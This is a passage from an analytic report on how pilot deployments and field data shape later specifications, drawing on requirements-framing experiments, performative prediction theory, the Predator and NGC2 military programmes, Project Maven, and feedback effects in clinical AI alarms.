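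Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, reanalysed these data and ran a second experiment with 34 students in Finland, this time listing the requirements in order of priority. Designs averaged 3.06 for originality when the list was framed as ideas and 2.06 when it was framed as requirements. However, the judges in both experiments found the "requirements" designs more practical, by 3.48 to 2.52 in Britain and 3.12 to 1.94 in Finland. For a hospital alarm, the gain in practicality might justify the loss of originality.

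| Experiment | List | Mean originality | Mean practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 42 students | Ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| Britain, 42 students | Requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Finland, 34 students | Ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Finland, 34 students | Prioritised requirements | 2.06 | 3.12 |

The samples were small, the task was far from safety-critical, and fixation may not have been the cause. Students who read "requirements" did rate the list as more important, but this rating had no clear relationship with how original their designs were. Mohanani and colleagues also suggest that fixated designers may overlook needs that aren't on the list. That would be the most worrying effect for safety, but they didn't test it.

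The experiments measure what designers do with a finished list, not how a pilot affects the people who write it. Those people are probably prone to fixation too. Still, fixation on a good first version may do little harm, since earlier research found that designers do better after seeing good examples than after seeing none.

### What the supplier gets paid for

The supplier that builds version 2 has to divide its engineers' time between work that the specification tests and work that it doesn't. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, developed a theory of this kind of choice, partly to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and their employees would respond strongly to a bonus. Their answer was that most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for the one that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the others.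 The blog Healthcare Economist gives the example of a mortgage broker who earns a fee for every new mortgage, regardless of whether the borrower is creditworthy.

A simplified version with two tasks shows how this works. Let *e₁* be the supplier's effort on the measured task and *e₂* its effort on the unmeasured one. The buyer pays *b* for each unit of measured work. The supplier also gains *m* from each unit of either kind, because it takes pride in its work or wants to protect its reputation. It chooses the efforts that maximise

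$$b e_1+m(e_1+e_2)-\tfrac12 e_1^2-\tfrac12 e_2^2-k e_1 e_2$$

The last three terms are the cost of effort. The number *k*, between 0 and 1, represents how much work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, for instance because the same engineers do both. Setting the derivative for each effort to zero gives

$$e_1=\frac{m}{1+k}+\frac{b}{1-k^2},\qquad e_2=\frac{m}{1+k}-\frac{kb}{1-k^2}$$

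as long as *e₂* isn't negative. Take *m* = 6 and *k* = ½. With no reward, the supplier puts 4 units into each task. A reward of 3 raises measured effort to 8 and cuts unmeasured effort to 2, and a reward of 6 gives 12 and 0. The buyer never penalised the unmeasured work. The supplier drops it because its engineers are busy with the work that pays.

If *k* is 0, the reward does not affect the unmeasured task. If *k* is positive, the buyer may still gain overall, because the supplier does more work in total. Ignoring the cost of the reward, the buyer loses only if a unit of unmeasured work is worth more than 1/*k* units of measured work, which is two units in this example. Safety work could easily be worth that much.

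The hospital's specification sets a threshold and a test for the acceptance rate, but not for how the system behaves when the laboratory feed fails. The pilot has therefore helped to decide which task is measured. A supplier under pressure will tune the alarm until nurses accept 60% of alerts, and may put off work on handling feed failures. The model isn't a perfect fit, because a supplier gains nothing by exceeding a threshold. One that passes easily may have time for other work, so the risk of neglect should be greatest when the thresholds are hard to meet. The model is theoretical, and applying it to suppliers of AI systems is an inference.

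### When a system changes its own data

A pilot also changes what happens on the ward. Suppose a nurse responds to an alert and treats the patient, who stays stable. The log contains an alert with no deterioration after it, as it would after a false alarm. If the hospital requires version 2 to produce fewer alerts like this, the developers may silence some of the most useful ones.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of such feedback loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome that it is supposed to predict. A bank might decide that a borrower is likely to default and charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the theory, *θ* stands for the settings of a model and *D(θ)* for the distribution of data that results when people use it. The loss *ℓ(z; θ)* is a score for how badly the model does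 on case *z*, with lower scores being better. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Developers usually can't minimise this directly, because they don't know how the data would change under a model they haven't tried. Instead, they retrain on the data produced under the current model:

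$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data gathered during its own deployment returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss has a suitable shape and the data don't change too much when the model does. This will look like success to the developers, because the model fits the latest data as well as it can and further retraining changes nothing.

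But a stable model isn't necessarily the best one. In one of their examples, a model predicts the outcome for two groups, and *θ* is how far its prediction for each group lies from 0.5. Without any predictions, the true distance would be 0.2, but the predictions increase it by 0.2 times *θ*. Retraining from zero gives a *θ* of 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25. The average error is smallest when *θ* is about 0.33, because exaggerated predictions partly come true and make the outcomes easier to predict. Improving accuracy this way may harm people. For example, a bank could make its predictions more accurate by pushing risky borrowers into default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to steer events toward a particular outcome.

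Retraining can even lead to the worst model available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which, with suitable numbers, the performative risk is −*θ*²/4 and each round of retraining multiplies *θ* by three-quarters. A model with *θ* = 1 has a risk of −0.25. On the data from that model, a new model with *θ* = 0.75 has a lower loss of −0.28, so the developers adopt it. The data then change in response, and the new model's risk rises to −0.14, worse than the old model's. The same thing happens in every round as *θ* approaches zero, where the risk is highest. The example proves that retraining can fail in this way, but doesn't show that such failures are common.

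Field data can also make a system look more accurate than it is. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) studies systems whose predictions end up in their later training data, such as a house-price model that learns from sales at prices it recommended. If people follow the predictions closely enough, the measured errors can shrink toward zero, because developers are increasingly testing the model against its own earlier output. The paper's experiments used synthetic data.

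People who write a specification from pilot data are doing by hand roughly what retraining does automatically, so they could have the same problems. The analogy is inexact, because the theory assumes that a given model always produces the same data, while a hospital's staff and patients change between versions.

### One memorable failure

Besides overlooking problems the pilot didn't reveal, people can give too much weight to one it did. Suppose a sensor slips off a patient's finger one night, the alarm stays silent and the patient dies. The family talks to a newspaper, and the hospital then requires version 2 to sound whenever a sensor loses contact for ten seconds. If sensors slip off 50 times a day, nearly always because a patient turned over in bed, nurses will get 50 extra alerts a day and may become slower to answer the rest.

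The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973 that people tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people listened to lists naming 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Asked which sex had more names, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Similarly, a death that everyone on a ward remembers could lead people at a requirements meeting to overestimate how common such deaths are, although the experiment studied memory, not specifications.

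The experiments by Mohanani and colleagues suggest that such a requirement may be hard to remove. Students rated the same list as more important when its items were called "requirements". The average rating out of 5 was 4.10 with that label and 3.14 without it in Britain, and 3.94 and 2.29 in Finland. Someone who joins the project a year later will see only that the alarm "shall" sound after ten seconds, and may assume there was a good reason for the number.

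However, a single failure can be good evidence. The death revealed that the alarm had no response to a lost sensor, which would be worth fixing even if it had harmed nobody. The mistake was to choose ten seconds without asking how often sensors slip or how the extra alerts would affect other patients. The hospital should also compare this problem with the alarm's other failures to decide how much of the developers' time it deserves. Those failures include 30 deteriorating patients whom the alarm missed and nobody recorded, so someone has to go back and look for them first.

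## What happened when military prototypes became programmes?

The US military often lends prototypes to its units before deciding what to buy, and its auditors and testers publish much of what they learn. Their reports let readers follow two systems from early trials to written requirements and large purchases. The Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft of the 1990s, wasn't an AI system, but its record is unusually complete. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a battlefield network with AI tools, which the Army has been testing since 2024 and hopes to give to 11 divisions.

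### A drone nobody had asked for

The Predator began in 1994 as an Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration, a Pentagon scheme in which troops spent two to four years trying out prototypes made from mature technology. It was a slow, propeller-driven drone that could stay up for most of a day and send back live video. The contractor delivered the first one for trials within six months, and Predators were flying over Bosnia about a year after the first flight.

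None of the armed services had a formal requirement for such a drone, and few of their leaders wanted one. Van Atta, Kneece and Lippitz (2016), in *Assessment of Accelerated Acquisition of Defense Programs*, argue that nobody could have specified the requirements in advance, because the people who would use the drone didn't know what it could do. After the demonstration, commanders began to ask for drones like it.

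In August 1997, the Pentagon approved initial production without any further development. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1998), a report by the office that audits federal spending for Congress, called this premature. An early assessment had already found problems with the drone's reliability, documentation and pilot training. Nobody had designed the demonstration to evaluate several other things, including:

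- whether the drone could survive enemy action
- how easily crews could maintain and supply it
- how accurately it located targets
- what training its crews needed
- how many people it took to run

GAO also interviewed officials from the military's test agencies. They liked the demonstrations, but none accepted them as a substitute for an operational test, in which independent testers try a system under realistic conditions and judge it against stated requirements. They considered the demonstrations too informal and unstructured, and there was no defined requirement to measure performance against. People can learn a great deal from any pilot that comes before the specification, but the system can't fail, because nobody has yet decided what would count as failure.

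The Pentagon replied that some demonstrated systems could go into production without a separate development phase. It agreed to limit how many prototypes it bought until there had been enough testing to justify more. GAO answered that evidence of a system's usefulness doesn't show that it is ready for production.

### The requirements of July 1997

The Air Force approved a requirements document for the Predator in July 1997, the year after the demonstration ended. Its top priorities were a de-icing system, a radio link to air traffic controllers, better transponders for identifying the drone as friendly, and a repackaged ground control station. These look like requests from people who had spent a winter flying a drone in crowded European airspace, although the public record doesn't show who proposed them.

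Several of the thresholds in the document were hard to meet, according to figures in *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System* and *Annual Report FY2001* (2002), both from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office. This indicates that the Air Force did not simply copy the drone's performance into the document.

| Measure | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a mission | 25 hours | 10.9 hours on average in the field, 1996–97 |
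| Average time between failures that affected a mission | 40 hours | 36 hours in the field by December 1997 |
| Share of time a drone is watching an area 400 nautical miles away | 75% | About 60%, estimated from a test in 2000 |
| Error in locating a target | Within a set limit | About twice the limit in the 2000 test |

The first two rows are related. Leaving out missions that weather affected, 74% of field missions finished without a system failure that forced the crew to abort. Suppose that failures are equally likely in every hour of flight and happen every *M* hours on average. The chance that a mission of *t* hours avoids one is then

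$$R(t)=e^{-t/M}$$

With *M* at 36 hours, this gives a success rate of 74% for a 10.9-hour mission, which matches the field record, and just under 50% for a 25-hour mission. DOT&E also predicted that fewer than half of the longer missions would succeed. Even a drone that met the 40-hour requirement would have completed only about 54% of 25-hour missions. DOT&E warned that the true rates might be lower, because most flights had been too short to reveal failures that occur late in long missions.

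DOT&E couldn't properly assess how well crews could maintain and supply the drone in the field because nobody there had collected the data reliably. The drone had been in regular use for almost two years by then, so the problem was poor record keeping rather than too little use.

### The trouble with ice

Weather affected nearly half of the missions that commanders requested between March 1996 and December 1997. Icing affected 12% of all missions, and poor visibility or low cloud at takeoff affected another 10%. DOT&E expected the de-icing system to improve mission completion by less than 10%, because crews would still avoid launching if icy conditions persisted at the base or the target. About 40% of missions would still have weather problems.

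The de-icing wings also cut the drone's flight time from 30 hours and 18 minutes to 21 hours and 49 minutes. The Air Force's top-priority upgrade therefore left the drone unable to complete the 25-hour missions described in the same document.

The people who wrote the requirements were worried about ice before DOT&E published its figures, and they may have had good reason. *The Little Predator That Could* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002) reports that at least three Predators crashed in the Afghanistan campaign, two of them because ice formed on their wings. The Air Force had not said whether these aircraft carried the de-icing system. A count of completed missions would give no extra weight to a lost aircraft, so it probably understated the value of de-icing. Still, a vivid failure could have received more attention than it deserved.

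### The test, three years later

The Air Force's testers finally ran the Predator's operational test in October 2000, at a base in Nevada. They used four aircraft, a ground station and 58 people, and included seven days of continuous operations. DOT&E judged the Predator mainly against the 1997 requirements and reported that it was "not operationally effective or suitable".

Besides the target location errors, there were problems in three of the five areas that the demonstration had left out. Maintenance crews found their technical manuals inadequate, and preventive maintenance was due every 19.4 hours on average, although the drone was supposed to fly for at least 20 hours at a time. The system was also hard to learn, which affected training. The public report has no separate finding on staffing or on whether the drone would survive enemy fire.

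The 2000 test also showed that an earlier forecast had been optimistic. In 1998, DOT&E had used field data in a computer simulation to predict that a Predator would be watching the target area about 80% of the time if a second drone arrived before the first one left. DOT&E cautioned that this assumed a full supply of spare parts and better maintenance than crews had yet achieved. The estimate from the 2000 test, with the same relief procedure, was 60%.

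Bad weather grounded the drone three times during the test, and the testers completed only about half the planned flying hours. A commander banned the de-icing wings, the highest-priority upgrade, after the programme office discovered an unsafe flight profile, so the test provided no evidence on them. DOT&E still considered the test adequate for its conclusions.

The Predator only partly supports the idea that gaps in a pilot deployment carry over into the next specification. The demonstration hadn't evaluated target location accuracy, but the requirements still included a limit on it. The larger problem was that the requirements had little effect on what the Air Force bought, because it had received or ordered ten of its 12 planned systems (each with four aircraft) before the test. It had bought all 12 by the time DOT&E published its annual report. DOT&E also found that assessments since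 1995 had identified many of the same shortfalls, which nobody had corrected.

### The Predator at war

By the time DOT&E's verdict became widely known, the Predator was flying over Afghanistan, and many officers thought it was doing very well. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes an Air Force general's reaction to the test report: "That's very interesting, because it's working well with us." AC-130 gunship crews could watch a Predator's video of a target while flying to it and open fire as soon as they arrived. During the Kosovo war, two years earlier, ground staff had relayed what they saw in the video piecemeal, usually by voice.

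DOT&E attributed the difference to how the drone was used in the field. Commanders gave it tasks well within its known limits, and crews had found "somewhat effective but often cumbersome" ways around many of its faults. The Air Force's own testers acknowledged the same faults but rated the drone effective "but not without limitations and difficulties". So the two groups of testers mostly disagreed about the standard. DOT&E assessed whether the Predator could do the missions in the requirements document. If the Air Force had based that document on what the drone was already doing well in Bosnia, the Predator might have passed easily despite the same faults.

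The military could also tolerate losing Predators, because each cost about $2.5 million and had nobody on board. It had lost about 20 by early 2002, most of them over enemy territory, according to an Air Force official. At least for the US military, most failures were recoverable, in the sense used to describe OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment.

The Predator's main new capability came from field use and experiments, and wasn't in the original requirements. By the end of the Kosovo war, the Air Force had fitted some Predators with lasers to mark targets for other aircraft, and it later added missiles. In early trials, 12 of 16 missiles scored direct hits on old tanks. The Air Force described this work as experimental, and the independent testers at DOT&E took no part in it and received no test results. The armed drone became one of the best-known weapons of the next decade.

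Van Atta and colleagues compared the Predator with ten other accelerated programmes. They report that the military eventually bought 248 Predators for $3.3 billion, although the programme had completed only 15 of the 57 documents it would normally have needed. They contrast the Predator with the Future Combat System, on which the Army spent more than $10 billion before the Pentagon cancelled it. They attribute the difference partly to a willingness to fit the requirements to what was available. This is a serious argument for basing requirements on a prototype, since an ambitious specification written in advance can waste far more money than a modest one based on something that works. But they selected their 11 programmes from about 330, so their cases can't show how often either approach succeeds.

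Global Hawk, a larger drone from the same demonstration scheme, had a similar history. In *Innovative Development*, Drezner and Leonard (2002) found that its demonstration met its main goals faster and more cheaply than a traditional programme could have. Turning the demonstration into a regular programme was harder, partly because of how it had worked. Drezner and Leonard recommended involving the eventual users much earlier.

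A later Global Hawk trial in Australia shows that a successful demonstration may reveal little about ordinary use. The aircraft completed 13 of 14 planned flights in 2001, but the manufacturers' engineers were in the control station every time. It also carried special equipment for watching the sea that the US Air Force did not require. DOT&E found it difficult to extract data that applied to the standard version.

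Haste can also delay a system. The THAAD missile interceptor failed in the first six of its eight attempts to hit a target. An expert panel concluded that the programme had "rushed to failure". DOT&E blamed the early failures largely on pressure to field a prototype quickly, and said they set the programme back several years.

### A network built with soldiers

The Army usually gives its units separate computer systems for artillery, supply, airspace and other functions. NGC2 is supposed to replace them with shared data that soldiers can use through many applications, some of which use AI. The Army divides the system into four layers: applications, data, computers, and the radios and satellite links that connect users.

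The Army began with a broad document, the Characteristics of Need, rather than a detailed specification, and has updated it twice since May 2024, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). Lessons from test events led to new requirements, including greater resilience and the use of AI to support decisions. Results from a 2024 event also led the Army to refine the requirements for each layer. More detailed documents, some for particular types of unit, are still in development.

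The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado has tested a version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) led by the defence company Anduril, while the 25th in Hawaii has tested one from Lockheed Martin. Anduril's team took part in the first experiments before winning the prototype contract, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*. Walker (2026) reports in *Army leaders encourage industry to 'bring your core strength'* that Army leaders wanted to replace traditional, prescriptive requirements with continuous experimentation and feedback. Developers and soldiers work side by side at the exercises, and some software changes take only weeks.

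GAO has found that successful companies start developing a product with broad aims, make them more specific as they learn, and keep asking whether the product is still worth building. It judged that the Army's use of feedback and flexible requirements generally follows this pattern. Feedback had already helped an earlier project, meant as a stopgap until NGC2 was ready. Trials in mud, mountains and forest led the Army to recommend stronger, waterproof versions of the project's commercial equipment.

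GAO's main criticisms concern time and money. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of 2032, but it hasn't worked out which units will get the system in which year or what the whole rollout will cost. The equipment, software and licences for the 4th Infantry Division alone cost over $1 billion. In October 2026, the general responsible for the next stage said the timing depended on available resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

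GAO's position may not have changed much since 1998. It has long favoured early trials with users, and it still wants officials to have enough information to stop a project. For the Predator, it wanted more testing before production. For NGC2, its two formal recommendations are for a detailed schedule and a cost estimate, which could show that the system is unaffordable but not that it is unsafe.

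### Passwords and permissions

An early version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly enter long, complex passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, commanders pressed the suppliers to change it. Soldiers can now log in once, while other security checks run in the background. A designer who had not used the tablet in the field might never have noticed the problem.

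In September 2025, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, described very different problems in an internal memo. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," she wrote, adding that the Army couldn't verify that the software was secure. According to Stone, a Reuters reporter, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. Some applications from outside companies hadn't gone through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli called the prototype "very high risk" because an enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

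Soldiers were unlikely to report these security gaps. People may complain when they cannot open a file they need, but few complain about having too much access, which might even make the system more convenient. The Army could not have discovered misuse from its records either, because the system did not log what users did. A security official examined the system and found the gaps, which months of user feedback might not have revealed.

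The two problems are a good real example of the difference between a fault that gets in people's way and one that doesn't, though the comparison is imperfect. They came to light at different times and in different ways, and the public record doesn't show whether the engineers who fixed the login could otherwise have worked on access controls.

In *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, Collins (2025) reports that Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the Army's security process had helped the programme to sort through the vulnerabilities quickly and mitigate them. On this view, the memo shows the process working as it should, since a prototype is the right place to find such flaws. But Chiulli had also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", which is harder to fix with a software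 update.

There are signs of improvement. An official told Axios that by July 2026 the Army was scanning every application's code and assessing its risks before use. During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour by one application and automatically isolated it. This suggests the Army can now see at least some of what happens on the network. But these accounts come from the Army itself and don't establish that it has closed every gap described in the memo.

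A version of Congress's annual defence bill would have withheld half of the system's development funds until the Army reported on its spending plans, according to The Washington Times (2025). Congress also wanted the Army to prove that the system could get the National Security Agency's certification for strong encryption, a requirement that doesn't depend on anything going wrong in a trial.

In January 2026, the Army's under secretary, Michael Obadal, warned companies to bring their criticisms of NGC2 to the Army and not to Congress, according to Breaking Defense's *Army official to industry*. He said mixed messages create doubt and slow the system down. If the Army relies on feedback to find out what is wrong, it has a good deal to lose by discouraging people from complaining to outsiders, even though companies have commercial reasons to criticise a rival's product.

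### "Not stressed to the fullest capacity"

The Army's test command evaluated an exercise by the 4th Infantry Division in January and February 2026. According to GAO, the command concluded that the radios and satellite links were resilient and effective, "while not stressed to the fullest capacity". If someone later turned this result into a threshold, the specification could require only the performance the links had shown under a moderate load.

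The evaluators also planned tests of how the data layer works when connections are poor or missing, a review of the system's vulnerabilities, and a study of how well it would survive new threats. The Army therefore knew about this gap and had a plan to fill it, which was considerably better than what happened with the Predator.

The 4th Infantry Division met 11 of 13 critical objectives at an exercise in December 2025, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, and its commander called the testing "massively successful". But each exercise has its own goals, according to GAO. Meeting 12 of 13 at the next exercise wouldn't show that the system had improved unless the goals were equally hard.

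A much harder trial took place in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers used the system for ten days against an opposing force. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) draws on a reporter's observation of four of those days. Soldiers liked the live map of everyone's location and some of the AI applications. They also said that equipment overheated, connections failed fairly often, and some applications didn't show all the data they needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Nurses in the hospital study seldom reported such workarounds, but the division's commander told reporters about this one himself.

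As the exercise ended, the Army declared NGC2 ready to extend to more units. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) quotes the commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, as saying that the system was "functional but not optimized". General Christopher LaNeve told reporters that the Army would abandon any part that hadn't performed as claimed. Officials said they might drop some of the hardware and applications but didn't name any.

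Dropping the central part would be much harder. In June 2026, a month before the desert trial, the Army had chosen Anduril to lead the common data layer, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. Lockheed Martin now has the smaller role of helping to deploy Anduril's product. The Army had evidence from nearly a year of smaller trials, and it doesn't have to spend the full $20 billion, which is the maximum for the whole contract. Even so, as with the Predator, the largest commitment came before the most demanding test. In October, the Army awarded nine more companies a total of $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

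The next units may also have a harder time than the first. Ellis had come from the Army command responsible for new technology, and the Army gave him the division partly so that he could test NGC2, according to The Washington Times. His soldiers had months to get used to the system with developers nearby. Officials expect later units to adopt it more quickly. Those units will benefit from the lessons of the first two divisions, but they may not have a commander who took the job partly to make the system work.

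### The end of the joint requirements process

NGC2 has become a model for how the Pentagon now wants to buy many other things. On 7 November 2025, Pentagon leaders ordered the end of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which the military had used since 2003 to decide which major systems it needed. A service that wanted a new system had to document what its forces couldn't do, propose what the system should achieve, and get approval from a council of senior officers from all the services. The main purpose was to stop the services from buying overlapping systems that couldn't work together.

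JCIDS also made the services consider things that a trial might not show. Its manual required them to address a standard list of topics in their requirements, including survivability and long-term maintenance, or explain why one didn't apply. Those two topics are close to areas that the Predator demonstration left out. A checklist like this can produce empty paragraphs, but it makes someone consider each topic before anything goes wrong.

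Critics thought the process was far too slow, though GAO found in 2021 that the military's Joint Staff lacked reliable data on how long its reviews took. In *Required to Fail* (2025), written for the Hudson Institute, William Greenwalt and Dan Patt called for the Pentagon to abolish the process and fund experiments instead. Like Parnas and Clements on software, they doubted that people can specify their needs in detail years ahead.

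The Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) sets out the replacement. Each service now sets its own requirements, unless the law requires otherwise. The council of senior officers ranks the most important military problems every year instead of approving documents. A new group works with companies on these problems and runs "experimentation campaigns". Another board can recommend funding for solutions that do well in these campaigns.

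Unlike a long document, this lets a company show that its product works and lets officers compare it with others before they commit to a design. Ranking problems also leaves people free to consider untried solutions, which could reduce fixation on the existing system.

The risk is that the experiments will determine what counts as important. Organisers must consider command and control and whether systems can work together, so the reform keeps part of JCIDS's original purpose. But the memo doesn't mention safety or operational testing. It tells the services to remove reviews and certifications that add little value without explaining how to recognise them, and a certification that prevents a rare accident may appear to add nothing for years. The memo also asks every organisation whether it is speeding up delivery.

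Other laws still require operational tests of major weapons, so the memo doesn't remove every safeguard. But the Pentagon had cut the staff of DOT&E by about half in May 2025, leaving fewer independent testers to examine what the experiments produce.

The two sides disagree about whether it is worse to move too slowly or too quickly. Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, argues that the biggest risk to national security is moving too slowly, according to the U.S. Army. An army may lose a war while it spends ten years perfecting a radio. Thomas Christie, who ran DOT&E at the time of its Predator verdict, warned in the introduction to the DOT&E report that there may not be enough time to "get it right" once soldiers have the weapon. He also wanted faster testing and didn't think speed and rigour had to conflict.

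### Thirty days to adopt a new model

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 applies the same preference for speed to commercial AI models. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, told it to make the latest models available to its forces within 30 days of their public release. The department is to treat a supplier's ability to meet this deadline as a primary criterion when buying models. The strategy also created a board that can waive internal rules. According to the strategy, the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment.

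Militaries have good reasons to want new models quickly. A newer model may make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, and an adversary may already be using something better. Developers improve their models so often that one could be obsolete by the time it passes a year-long review.

But a month doesn't leave much time to learn how a model behaves in military work. The 4th Infantry Division tested NGC2 for most of a year, and the desert trial at the end still revealed problems with heat and connections. A model can pass a set of standard tests within 30 days, but those tests will mostly cover known failures. The strategy also makes speed easy to measure. If officials have no equally clear threshold for safety, Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that suppliers will put more effort into meeting the deadline. A contract with strict safety tests could prevent this.

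### From drone video to a general platform

Project Maven shows how far a successful pilot can spread. The Pentagon started it in April 2017 with the narrow task of helping analysts find people, vehicles and other objects in the huge amount of drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. The first version of the software was in use by the end of that year. Almost from the start, its developers corrected it and retrained it on field data as analysts worked with it.

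Thousands of Google employees objected to the company's role in Project Maven, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract. The employees opposed building technology for war, so making the software more accurate would not have resolved their objection. The project continued with other companies.

By 2024, Maven had a much broader role. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, the positions of friendly forces and other data, and helps staff choose targets and plan attacks. The Pentagon awarded Palantir a $480 million contract that year and raised the limit to about $1.3 billion in 2025. NATO also bought a version. Supporters point to exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which a small team using the system did work that once needed a far larger staff.

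The software was less impressive at recognising objects in unfamiliar conditions. In 2024, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and that its accuracy could fall to about 30% in snow. Maven began with video from the Middle East, so a shortage of snowy examples may partly explain the drop, although snow can also make a tank harder for anyone to see. Soldiers planning to use the system in northern Europe would need a separate requirement for snow, but a successful pilot over Iraq and Syria would have given them little reason to write one.

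## How do early clinical tools shape the ones that follow?

A military prototype influences its successor mostly through the people who write the requirements. An early medical AI tool can also shape later tools by changing how staff treat patients, because developers train the next tool on those patients' records. If the tool is the first of its kind, regulators may also make the evidence they required from its maker a condition for every later product of the same type.

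### When an alarm works

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with low blood pressure and worrying blood results, and 40 of them would deteriorate without early treatment. Version 1 of an alarm for deterioration flags all 100. Nurses respond, and treatment prevents half of the 40 cases, so the hospital's records show 20 deteriorations among 100 patients. A developer who trains version 2 on these records will get a model that estimates the risk for such patients at 20%. If version 2 flags only patients with an estimated risk above 30%, it will not flag similar patients in the future, nurses will no longer treat them early, and 40 of every 100 will deteriorate.

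More generally, suppose that a share *p* of flagged patients would deteriorate without an alert. If staff act on a share *a* of the alerts, and acting prevents a share *e* of the deteriorations, the recorded risk is

$$p\,(1-ae)$$

The better the alarm and the treatment work, the lower the risk the next model will learn for these patients. Version 2's estimate of 20% is in a sense correct, since that is the true risk for patients on a ward that uses version 1, but the hospital is about to switch version 1 off. This is a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is about.

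In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated the problem with the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. In their first scenario, they divided the records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict which patients would die. To simulate doctors using the model in the next period, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for a chosen share of the patients whose deaths it correctly predicted. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

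*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports how retraining affected the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. The model was set to catch 90% of deaths each time. When doctors prevented just 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining cut specificity from 44% to 27%. Among 1,000 survivors, that would mean 730 false alarms instead of 560. Across different conditions, the model lost 9% to 39% of its original specificity after one retraining.

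These losses seem large for so few prevented deaths, and another assumption may explain part of them. The main simulations also assumed that staff would neglect some patients the model predicted would survive, and that 1% of those who would otherwise have survived died as a result. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model catches 90% of deaths with a specificity of 60%, then preventing 5% of the correctly predicted deaths changes four or five recorded outcomes, while the neglect changes five or six. Raising the share of prevented deaths from 5% to 50% lowered average specificity only from 48% to 41%, which also suggests that something else contributed. However, Vaid and colleagues report that retraining did damage even with little or no neglect.

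A tool for one condition can also affect a later tool for another, even if the later tool's developers have never heard of the first. In the second scenario, doctors first used a model that predicted kidney injury, which can lead to death. By preventing some of these injuries, they also prevented some deaths. A new model for predicting death then had 8% to 15% lower specificity than it would otherwise have had.

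Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies. They either gave the new model data on which patients staff had treated because of a prediction, or left those patients out of the training data. Each remedy helped somewhat, but neither fully restored performance. Leaving those patients out also removes many of the sickest. Both remedies require hospitals to record whether staff acted on each prediction. The invented hospital records whether a nurse accepted an alert, but not what the nurse did next.

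The simulations show that retraining can go wrong in this way, but not how often it does. Hospitals rarely know how many bad outcomes their tools have prevented. Patients and treatments also change for other reasons, which can make an old model worse than a retrained one. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model that predicted which emergency patients would be admitted had an average AUC of 0.875 over six years without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months (0.5 is no better than guessing). The model's predictions presumably had no effect on the records used, so this is a favourable case for retraining.

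Scotland's health service uses a tool called SPARRA to predict who will need emergency hospital care, and family doctors can see the scores. If doctors gave extra help to patients with high scores on version 3, those patients would look less risky in the records used to build version 4. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the precaution of showing doctors whichever version's score is higher. A patient with a risk of 40% on the old version and 20% on the new one still appears at 40%. This overstates the risk for some people, but it prevents the new version from removing a useful warning.

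### Predictions that people make come true

In the alarm example, a high risk score leads to more treatment. But doctors sometimes withhold a scarce or unpleasant treatment from patients who seem unlikely to benefit, which can make a prediction of a poor outcome come true.

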